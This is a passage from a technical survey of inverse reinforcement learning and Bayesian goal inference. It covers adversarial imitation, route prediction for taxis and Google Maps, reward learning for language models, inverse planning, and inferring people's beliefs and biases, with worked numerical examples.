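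Adversarial methods replace the reward with a classifier. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was already close to this. Its margin step finds a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and its planning step finds a policy that this classifier labels as the expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the learner runs its current policy and trains a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy, giving higher reward to pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator, and repeats both steps. GAIL requires running the policy in the environment or a simulator, but it doesn't require a table of probabilities.

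GAIL's output is a policy. For any state-action pair, the best possible discriminator gives

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the policy reach that pair. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere, and a reward computed from it expresses no preference at all. Before that point, it depends on how often people reach each state in the training environment. Rawat and Rust conclude that such a reward fails when the environment changes.

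Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, from Fu and colleagues in 2018, is an attempt to get a reusable reward out of the same contest. Its discriminator has to compute its score from three parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping. During training, h can absorb the part of the score that reflects where an action leads, leaving g with the reward itself. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h. The four-legged "ant" that learned a new crawl after losing the use of two legs used an AIRL reward, and the controller that failed came from GAIL.

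Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the true reward depends only on the state. The kitchen example doesn't meet the second condition, because the owner dislikes the act of cleaning. If the learner still restricted g to states, it would wrongly conclude, as in the previous section, that she doesn't mind cleaning. If it let g depend on actions, changes in h could offset changes in g, and the original ambiguity would return.

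Economists address this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction and pay by the chapter. Reading has an immediate cost and a payoff that may be several chapters away, so the rewards depend on actions. Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero and ends the process, which was enough to separate g from h. From the inferred reward, they predicted that publishers would earn more by making weak chapters free and charging for the gripping ones. This prediction depends on the assumption that giving up has zero reward. If readers feel some regret at abandoning a story, the learner's estimate of how much they enjoy reading on will be wrong.

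### From taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL by using it to predict taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh from the start and end of each trip. They had GPS data from 25 drivers, collected over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features recorded a path's miles on each type of road and its number of each type of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on 7,403 others.

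| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann, turn by turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assuming that drivers take the fastest route correctly predicts most of the distance they drive. IRL raises that share by about six percentage points, one and a half of which come from the choice between the two probabilistic models. The helicopter project described in the first section also relied on chosen features.

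*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the study discussed in the first section, applied the same ideas to the world's road network. Barnes and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. Their baseline, the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, was correct for 42.8 per cent of car trips worldwide. The IRL model was correct for 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, for which they had data only from some regions, the gain was 24 per cent.

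To reduce the computation required, Barnes and colleagues combined two kinds of planner. They account for all onward paths during the first few decisions, as maximum entropy IRL does, and then assume the traveller takes the single best route, which a standard search finds quickly. The model was most accurate when the switch came after ten decisions, and it trained 70 per cent faster than with full maximum entropy. Even so, training the final model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan in this mixed way.

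Their comparisons in nine test cities suggest that the algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. Maximum entropy IRL matched 45.2 per cent of car trips with a simple linear reward, and 50.1 per cent with a reward that combined a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every road segment. The new algorithm matched 50.3 per cent with the same combined reward.

Some of those learned rewards can't be preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Travellers drove through anyway, and the model fitted this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the recommendation by offsetting the map's error. If someone closed the gate, the learned reward would still favour routes through it. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation at the time, so the model may have partly learned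 their readiness to follow Google's earlier suggestions.

IRL has since become common in research on self-driving cars. Rawat and Rust quote a 2025 assessment by Wang and colleagues, who credit it with "great success in predicting trajectories" and with guiding vehicles in driving environments that the demonstrations didn't include. This is a general assessment rather than a measured result. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to make the inferred reward easier to interpret by treating each of several named values as a separate reward function. The learner infers what each value means in the task and how much weight a given person puts on it. They evaluate the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on roads modelled on Shanghai's.

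### Training language models from demonstrations

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, model this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The dynamics are therefore deterministic and completely known, so only the reward is missing.

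Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on demonstrations, fits the model to predict each next token in a collection of good answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behavioural cloning and has the same weakness. The model trains on text that the demonstrators wrote, but in use it continues its own text. After one mistake, it is in a situation that the demonstrations cover less well, so further mistakes are more likely. They cite a bound from Ross and colleagues (2011). If the model errs at a rate of ε on the demonstrators' text, the expected number of errors over T tokens can grow as T²ε. If it instead trains on situations that its own policy produces, with an expert supplying the right action, the number grows only as Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of 100 tokens, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1. Both are worst cases, and they don't show how much a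 fine-tuned model loses in practice.

Inverse reinforcement learning can train a language model on its own text without an expert available during training. The learner first fits a reward model to the demonstrations, for example by training a classifier to separate the experts' answers from the model's. It then uses the reward model to train the language model on answers the language model generates. Because the dynamics are known, the language model can generate as many answers as the budget allows.

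Sun and van der Schaar see two further advantages of learning a reward over fine-tuning. A reward model can score finished answers, so a system can write several and return the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning alone gives the system no way to choose among its answers. Training on a reward also lets the system discover methods that don't appear in any demonstration. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length and correct itself. But a rule can often check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so DeepSeek-R1's success is better evidence for training on a reward than for inferring one from demonstrations.

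They also use the term IRL broadly, and count RLHF as a form of it, since developers mostly learn rewards from comparisons and not from demonstrations. The usual formula makes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depend on the difference in reward:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Boltzmann model applied to a choice between two answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, does not use a separate reward model. It assumes that the language model's own probabilities follow the exponential formula, and calculates the difference in reward from the logarithms of those probabilities, much as the learner in the kitchen calculated 0.8 from how often the owner cleaned.

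When a system only writes text, each new token always goes on the end, so the dynamics never change in the way that misled the kitchen robot. Once the system can run programs or send messages, its actions have consequences outside the text, and the problem comes back.

### What the successful tasks share

In all these tasks, the learner knew the dynamics or could easily try out its policy. A road map shows where each turn leads, a simulator computes what happens next, and in text generation each new token is added to the text so far. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics or how to experiment safely, it has only the recordings and can't find out what would have followed from actions nobody took.

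The demonstrators were also skilled. Taxi drivers know their city, and the helicopter pilot was an expert. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator, which is little help if the demonstrator is bad at the task. To some extent, the researchers also selected for competence. In both routing studies, they discarded trips that went in loops because they assumed these were noise. Some of those drivers may have been lost, but others may have been looking for parking or showing a visitor around, and a model trained on the remaining trips has no information about what they wanted.

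Finally, most of the tests closely resembled the training data. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on other trips by the same drivers in the same city, and Barnes and colleagues took their training and test trips from the same two weeks. The ant with two disabled legs is an exception, but the designers had built that method to handle such changes. When Barnes and colleagues trained a model on one region's travellers and tested it on another's, its accuracy dropped, even though the task, features and algorithm were the same.

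## Bayesian inference of goals through a planning model

The feasible reward set doesn't rank its members, and the algorithms in the previous section keep only one of them. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a probability and revises it as more behaviour comes in, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

The prior, P(R), is how probable the learner considered the reward function R before observing anything. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have acted this way. To compute it, the learner runs a planner for each candidate reward function and checks how probable the demonstrator's actions are under the planner's output. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by P(behaviour) gives the posterior, P(R | behaviour). The division makes the posteriors of all the candidates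 add up to 1.

### Choosing where to eat

A person leaves her office for lunch. The trip to a café subtracts 1 from the value of eating there, and the longer trip to a noodle bar subtracts 2. The learner considers whether she is a café-lover, who values the café's meal at 3 and the noodles at 1, or a noodle-lover, who values the café's meal at 1 and the noodles at 3. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the last column of the table.

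| | Café | Noodle bar | Probability of choosing the noodle bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café-lover | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.05 |
| Noodle-lover | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.73 |

She walks to the noodle bar. If the learner started with even odds, the posterior probability that she is a noodle-lover is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or 94 per cent. If she had gone to the café, the learner would have been only 78 per cent sure that she was a café-lover, because the café is closer and a noodle-lover would go there on 27 per cent of days. The inference also depends on β. If β were 0.1, her choices would be close to random, and the same walk would raise the probability only from 50 to 55 per cent.

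The planner matters more when an action is only indirectly connected to its goal. Suppose the noodle bar takes only cash, the café takes cards, and the nearest cash machine is in the opposite direction from both. Going there first lowers the value of lunch by 0.5. If she sets off towards the machine, a learner that looked only at which restaurant she was approaching would learn nothing. For a noodle-lover, the detour followed by noodles is worth 0.5 and going straight to the café is worth 0, so she takes the detour with a probability of 0.62. A café-lover has no use for the cash and would lose 0.5 by fetching it, so she takes the detour with a probability of 0.38. The learner is now 62 per cent sure that she wants noodles, although she has been walking away from the noodle bar. If she then goes on to the noodle bar, the figure rises to 96 per cent. The same reasoning applies when someone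 fetches a key to open a door.

The detour on its own is weak evidence because a Q-value is calculated as if the person acts well afterwards. Someone who likes the café and heads to the cash machine by mistake can turn round, so the mistake lowers the Q-value only slightly and the Boltzmann formula makes it fairly likely.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), set up this calculation for all possible reward functions on a finite set of states. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her total reward, isn't experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. Each recorded action then counts as a separate piece of evidence, and the likelihood is a product with one factor for each action aᵢ in state sᵢ:

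exp(βQ(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ exp(βQ(sᵢ, a))

The sum is over all the actions available in sᵢ. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior combines these sums into a single constant, but the sums depend on the reward function. Treating them as constant in the restaurant example would give 88 per cent instead of 94.

The prior can express what the learner knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which most states don't matter. For a task with a definite goal, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range, because a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones. They also show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of their method. If the learner observes a complete optimal policy and uses a particular prior concentrated near zero, the most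 probable reward function is the one the algorithm returns.

The learner can list every candidate when there are two types of diner, but not when each of a thousand states has its own reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior using an algorithm they call PolicyWalk. It starts at a random reward function, finds the best policy for it, and then repeatedly proposes a small change to one reward. If the new function has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves there. If the new function is less probable, say half as probable, the algorithm moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each region of reward functions approximates that region's posterior probability. A small change in the reward usually changes the best policy little or not at all, so the algorithm can reuse its previous solution instead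 of planning from scratch.

A system that has to act on the result needs a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average of the sampled reward functions has the smallest expected loss. This follows because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under their average. After one walk to the noodle bar, the average values are 2.88 for noodles and 1.12 for the café's meal, so a robot fetching her lunch would go for noodles. Without evidence, both averages would be 2 and the robot would go to the café because it is closer. The theorem assumes that the robot can't wait or ask.

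In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The demonstrators were not quite optimal, as one had stopped learning early and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. A well-chosen prior helped further. In adventure games where a player collects treasure in a dungeon, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, and a prior that expressed this gave markedly better estimates than uninformed priors.

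### How people infer goals

Psychologists had long described people as understanding one another by reasoning backwards from actions, assuming that people act sensibly. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this idea into a numerical model and compared its output with the judgements of volunteers from MIT's subject pool.

The volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze, seen from above, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. They were told the dot was an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap the alien could pass through. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. In the model's planner, each step taken before reaching the goal carries a penalty proportional to the step's length, and the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of choosing each step.

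Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of what an alien's goal might be. In the simplest, it has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal at any step, with a small probability. In the third, it has one final goal but may want to stop somewhere on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that ignores the earlier path and assumes the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each account's predictions and the volunteers' average ratings in three experiments.

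| Account | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier moment | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because most paths pointed towards the same goal throughout. The two differed mainly when the wall had a gap but the alien went around the wall anyway. The gap was the shorter way to B, so an alien that wanted B should have used it. When the alien's latest steps led equally towards A and B, the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The planning models captured this, unlike the rule of thumb. A learner can only make this inference if it has a model of what the alien could have done instead.

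In the second experiment, participants judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point on a finished path, so a model with a single fixed goal had to give the same answer at every point. In the third, they saw several complete paths and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting place. If an alien has made a detour through the same square from several starting points, it probably wants to visit that square. Models with changing goals treated each detour as a change of mind, so they couldn't predict another.

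No account was best in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues fitted the settings, including β, separately for each one. They suggest that observers also infer which kind of goal an agent has. The volunteers knew in advance that the dot was pursuing a goal, and in the first two experiments they had only three to choose from. The correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. Planning models appear to describe how people interpret simple movements. But people can misread one another, and a learner that copied their reasoning perfectly would make the same errors.

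### Planners that stop thinking early

Ramachandran and Amir, like Baker and colleagues, assume that the demonstrator knows the best plan and sometimes slips when carrying it out. But people often fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues instead model mistakes as failures of planning.

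One of their tasks is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys, and three gems, one of which the player wants. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem picks up a key and uses it on the first door in her way. Behind that door is another, and she should have collected two other keys first. Now she can never reach the blue gem. According to the Boltzmann formula, the worse an action is for a goal, the less likely someone with that goal is to take it, so her mistake would be evidence that she didn't want the blue gem, whereas a human observer would conclude that she did.

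In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the player searches for a plan but stops after examining a random number of positions. With the settings they used to generate test data, that number averages about 38, in a maze with around 100,000 possible states. The search favours positions that seem close to the goal, with some randomness. She then follows the partial plan to the most recent position she considered, and searches again when she gets there or when something unexpected happens. Opening the first door brings her closer to the gem, so a player who stops searching early is likely to open it.

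Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the player moves, the algorithm gives more weight to guesses that match her actions and less to the others. When a guess's plan runs out, the algorithm runs the limited search again to extend it. It occasionally replaces unlikely guesses with new ones, so it can return to a goal that it ruled out too early. In the example above, it settles on the blue gem when the player unlocks the first door.

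In a small pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal in ten such games, six of which included failures or inefficient play. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Bayesian learner that used the Boltzmann model. In one game, the player turned back to fetch a second key that only the blue gem required. The Boltzmann learner kept favouring the yellow gem because its model treats undoing an earlier action as a fairly likely mistake, as with the café-lover at the cash machine.

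They also tested how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the actions.

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann learner | Boltzmann learner given the path in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

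The Boltzmann learner's scores of 33 and 5 per cent are no better than guessing. It has to work out a policy for every goal before the player moves, and on these tasks the calculation hadn't converged after 250,000 updates. For the last column, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concentrated the calculation on states along the path that the player would later take, which is impossible in real use. With that help, the Boltzmann learner ranked the true goal first more often than their own method did in all four tasks. Much of the new method's advantage therefore comes from needing less computation, but its model of the player still helps it reach a confident answer sooner. After a quarter of the actions in the block-stacking task, the new method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.47, while the assisted Boltzmann learner gave it 0.20, no better than chance among five goals.

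The inefficient players in these tests were simulated using the same kind of limited search that the algorithm assumes. Given the actions of five real people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in block stacking. When the simulated players used a much cruder estimate of their distance from the goal, the algorithm's accuracy in block stacking fell to 43 per cent.

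### Corrections, comparisons and instructions

People reveal what they want by doing a task themselves, but also by pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off or telling it what to do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices, so a learner can handle them with the same Boltzmann formula. The designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour.

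| What the person does | Her options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Every path she could have shown | That path |
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path she picks |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have made | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The robot's path so far, followed by standing still |
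| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any path that fits the words, with equal probability |

The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × the average reward of the paths it stands for). If a person switches a robot off, for example, that is evidence that she would rather have it stand still than finish what it was doing. The learner can combine a push, an instruction and a demonstration by updating the posterior after each of them. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential formula on the grounds that, among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, it makes the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

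A learner can infer different things from different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person is shown two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug, the learner can infer that she wants the robot to stay off the rug, but not how much she cares about reaching the goal. A demonstration is a choice among all paths, including those that never reach the goal, so it is evidence about both preferences.

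The inference depends on which options the person had, and the learner often can't see them. Suppose the robot from the restaurant example is going to fetch lunch, and the person can say "somewhere close", which means the café, or "anywhere", which gives each place an even chance. She says "anywhere". This is worth 0.5 to either type of person, but a café-lover would have got 2 by saying "somewhere close" and a noodle-lover would have got 0. The learner should therefore be 77 per cent sure that she wants noodles. But if she could also have said "noodles", a noodle-lover would probably have said so, and the figure falls to 64 per cent. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may get the implicit options wrong. Here, the learner's conclusion changes with the options it assumes, and the data don't show which options she had in mind.

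### Adding language models

A designer can't list every instruction a person might give and work out its probability, but a language model can estimate how probable a particular instruction is. CLIPS, a 2024 system, uses a language model to estimate how likely a person's words would be if she had a particular plan, and combines this with the evidence from her actions. If she asks for "that key" while walking towards a red door, her words could refer to any key, but her path makes some keys more likely than others. AutoToM, from 2025, uses a language model both to propose which of a person's mental states to include in the model of her and to estimate the probabilities. The system adds detail to the model if the answer remains uncertain.

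In both systems, Bayes' rule correctly combines the probabilities it is given but can't fix errors in them. If a language model underestimates how often people say "anywhere" out of politeness, the posterior will be wrong by a corresponding amount.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use a language model to supply part of the prior. Their example is a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her hand passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or she may mind a great deal but have been unable to attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues describe this by giving each feature its own β:

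P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁ + β₂θ₂f₂ + …)

Here f₁ is the path's total for the first feature, θ₁ is how much she cares about it and β₁ is how much attention she paid to it. The data depend on θ₁ and β₁ only through their product, β₁θ₁. If β₁ is zero, any value of θ₁ fits equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help determine it.

Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. It judges how wide the variation is by comparing it with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't care about the feature. Then it tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, and she gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. If the laptop matters to her, she now keeps the cup away from it. The researchers tested the method in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm.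 They report that these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or simply collecting more demonstrations.

The robot has to consider every set of features that the person might have neglected. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and twenty give over a million. Merker and colleagues therefore ask a language model which features are likely to matter for the task and concentrate the prior on those. This saves the person from pointless questions, but it relies on her concerns being typical. If she wants the cup kept away from a particular photograph and the language model rates photographs as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

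### Computation, priors and the list of goals

Planning for every candidate goal takes a lot of computation. In the maze with doors and keys, the ordinary Boltzmann learner needed 55 minutes of preparation before it could interpret the first move. In the intrusion task, with about 10³⁰ states, it needed five hours. Its inferences were still no better than guesses in either task. Sequential Inverse Plan Search needed about three seconds for the maze and six minutes for the intrusion task, because it plans only as far as the player has gone.

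*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents another way to reduce the computation that Bayesian IRL needs. PolicyWalk proposes a reward function and must then plan to find its Q-values. The newer algorithm proposes the Q-values and calculates the reward from them, which takes only simple arithmetic when the dynamics are known, as in the formula by Cao and colleagues in the section on ambiguity. It scales better than PolicyWalk on finite state spaces and also works on continuous ones.

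The prior has the same influence however fast the computation is. If the learner's prior had been that one person in a hundred prefers noodles, a single trip to the noodle bar would have raised the probability to just 13 per cent. Three trips would have raised it to 97 per cent, so a poor prior matters less as evidence accumulates, provided the candidates predict different behaviour. The kitchen's tidiness and cleaning rewards predict the same behaviour, so if the prior makes one twice as probable as the other, it will still be twice as probable after the learner has watched the owner cook and clean for ten years.

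The learner also can't infer a goal that isn't on its list. Suppose the person goes to the noodle bar because a friend works there. She values lunch there at 4 and lunch at the café at 1, so she chooses the noodle bar with a probability of 0.88. If the learner's list had included this goal and it had started with equal probabilities for all three, one trip would lead it to assign 53 per cent to the friend and 44 per cent to a love of noodles. Without the friend on its list, it assigns 94 per cent to a love of noodles, and that figure rises with every visit. This happens because the posterior probabilities must add up to 1 even when every candidate is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran all their tests with lists of 3 to 20 goals that included the right one, and they name the finite list as a limitation, since people's possible goals are endless.

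de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a learner could work out many goals that it has never seen anyone pursue. Almost nobody has had occasion to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet everyone can predict it, because a scorpion threatens other things that people care about. He proposes that learners should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a simple IRL system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A better one would infer that she wants to avoid the flu. In his formula, the value of being vaccinated comes from the difference it makes to her chances. If flu is worth −50 to her and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, being vaccinated is worth 3. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

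The learner could then predict what Miriam would do about a new disease or a different vaccine. He gives a formula for this but doesn't test it on data. The learner still needs to know some of her more basic values and the probabilities she assigns, which may differ from the true ones.

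## Inferring what the person knew as well as what they wanted

The learner in the restaurant example assigned a 94 per cent probability to the person who walked to the noodle bar wanting noodles. That figure assumes she knew the café was open. If she thought it was closed, her walk is much weaker evidence of her tastes, because someone who preferred the café would also have had little reason to go there. People act on what they believe, so a learner that assumes they know what it knows will attribute to preference choices that they made out of ignorance.

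### A false belief about the café

A task is partially observable when the person can't see its full state and has to act on what she believes about the rest. Suppose the café is open and the learner knows it, but the person can't see the café from her office. If she believes it is closed, she expects to lose 1 by making the trip and get no meal, so going there is worth −1 to her whichever type she is. The noodle bar is also worth −1 to a café-lover, so she is indifferent and chooses it with a probability of 0.5. It is worth 1 to a noodle-lover, who chooses it with a probability of 0.88. If the learner sees her go to the noodle bar and is certain that she thought the café was closed, it should be only 64 per cent sure that she is a noodle-lover.

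Usually the learner doesn't know what she believed. It then has to average over the possibilities, writing b for her belief:

P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | R, b) × P(b)

With an even chance that she thought the café was closed, the probabilities of walking to the noodle bar are:

| | Thinks the café is open | Thinks it is closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café-lover | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Noodle-lover | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

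The posterior for noodle-lover is now 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.27), or 75 per cent.

Her walk is also evidence about her belief. The probability that she thought the café was closed rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and if she is a café-lover, it is 91 per cent. The learner should therefore keep a probability for each combination of taste and belief. Suppose the next morning she passes the café, sees that it is open, and has lunch there. The learner that allowed for a false belief now assigns a probability of only 45 per cent to her being a noodle-lover. A learner that assumed she knew all along that the café was open still assigns 81 per cent, because it treats her visit to the café as a slip.

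### Inferring goals and beliefs together

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula for a person whose beliefs change as she acts. With g for her goal, sₜ for the state of the world at step t, bₜ for her belief and aₜ for her action, it is

P(g, beliefs | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over everything that could have happened in the world, and the product runs over the steps. Her choice of action depends on bₜ₋₁, what she believed, and not on sₜ₋₁, what was true. The same formula also applies when the learner knows less than the person does. The 2024 paper assumes that the person knows everything about her surroundings, and its learner infers the hidden state of the world along with her goal. For example, if someone who knows the neighbourhood walks past one cash machine to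 use another, the first is probably out of order.

The formula follows 2017 work by Chris Baker and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe as treating people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false. Baker and colleagues tested the idea with stories about food trucks. Suppose, in a story of this kind, that a falafel van sometimes parks in a square around the corner from the noodle bar. The person walks past the noodle bar to the corner, sees that the square is empty, and comes back for noodles. A record of her lunches would show only noodles. But if falafel is worth 3 more to her than noodles, and she thought there was an even chance of finding the van, then going to look was worth 1.5. If the extra walk takes 0.5 off that, she would go with a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.38 for someone who prefers noodles. A learner that started with even odds should now be 66 per cent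 sure that she prefers falafel, even though she ate noodles. If the learner instead assumes that she knew the square was empty, the detour is equally pointless whichever food she prefers, so the learner can't infer anything about her preference from it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Each candidate explanation combines a value for every restaurant, a belief about which restaurants are open, a level of random error, and a tendency (possibly zero) to give in to temptation or plan around it. In one example, a man takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. If he was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation for his route is that he values noodles highly. If he didn't think it was open, his route doesn't depend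 on how much he values noodles, so the learner can't infer that value from it. He may also have taken the long route to avoid passing a doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, and 31 others to explain why a man had walked to the farther of two doughnut shops. They sorted the written answers into categories that matched properties in the model. In both cases, the three most plausible explanations were the same for people and the model, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The model did so because temptation fits these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range. In another experiment, the researchers told 120 people that the man knew which places were open and showed them earlier trips on which he had gone to the vegetarian café. These people rated explanations involving temptation highest. The man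 was fictional, though, so the experiments could test only whether the model's inferences match people's. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Mistaken ideas of how things work

A person can see where she is and still be wrong about what her actions will do. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so a novice steering a spacecraft in a video game may brake too late and overshoot the landing pad. A learning algorithm that assumes she understands the physics would infer that she wanted to end up beyond it.

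Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this in two stages. In the first, the person does tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. The learner searches for the dynamics under which her actions would have been close to optimal, using the maximum causal entropy model described earlier. It can't use the usual method of learning dynamics from records of what happened after each action, because those show how the craft moves, not how she expected it to move. In the second stage, the learner uses the dynamics it inferred she believes in, instead of the true dynamics, to infer what she wants in new tasks.

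Several mistaken versions of the dynamics may explain the same actions equally well. If the learner has seen only one task, it can explain anything the person does by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations on several tasks, since a single set of beliefs must then account for all of them. They also try assuming that she has mixed up the controls, so that each outcome she expects is one that some available action could really produce.

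In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL inferred the wrong rewards from users with mistaken beliefs, but it inferred accurate rewards when given the beliefs learned in the first stage. The researchers then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, in which the player must land a craft between two flags. The dynamics the researchers recovered explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Using these dynamics, the system could also help a player without knowing her reward function. It worked out where she expected her action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

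The method relies on tasks with known rewards, which are easy to set up in a game but harder to find in someone's life. Reddy and colleagues say it can in principle work without them, but that learning the correct dynamics then usually becomes too difficult. They also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, which suits a user who has practised and still finds the controls unintuitive.

### What the person failed to notice

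Someone may also know that ice is slippery and still fail to take account of the ice in front of her. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that people plan with a simplified picture of the scene that contains only some of its objects. The value of a picture rises with how well the resulting plan would work in reality and falls with each object it contains. For example, a driver overtaking another car should think about the car in the next lane and can ignore one parked on the verge. Habit also affects what people attend to. A driver from North Dakota has learned to look out for ice, and one from southern California may not have.

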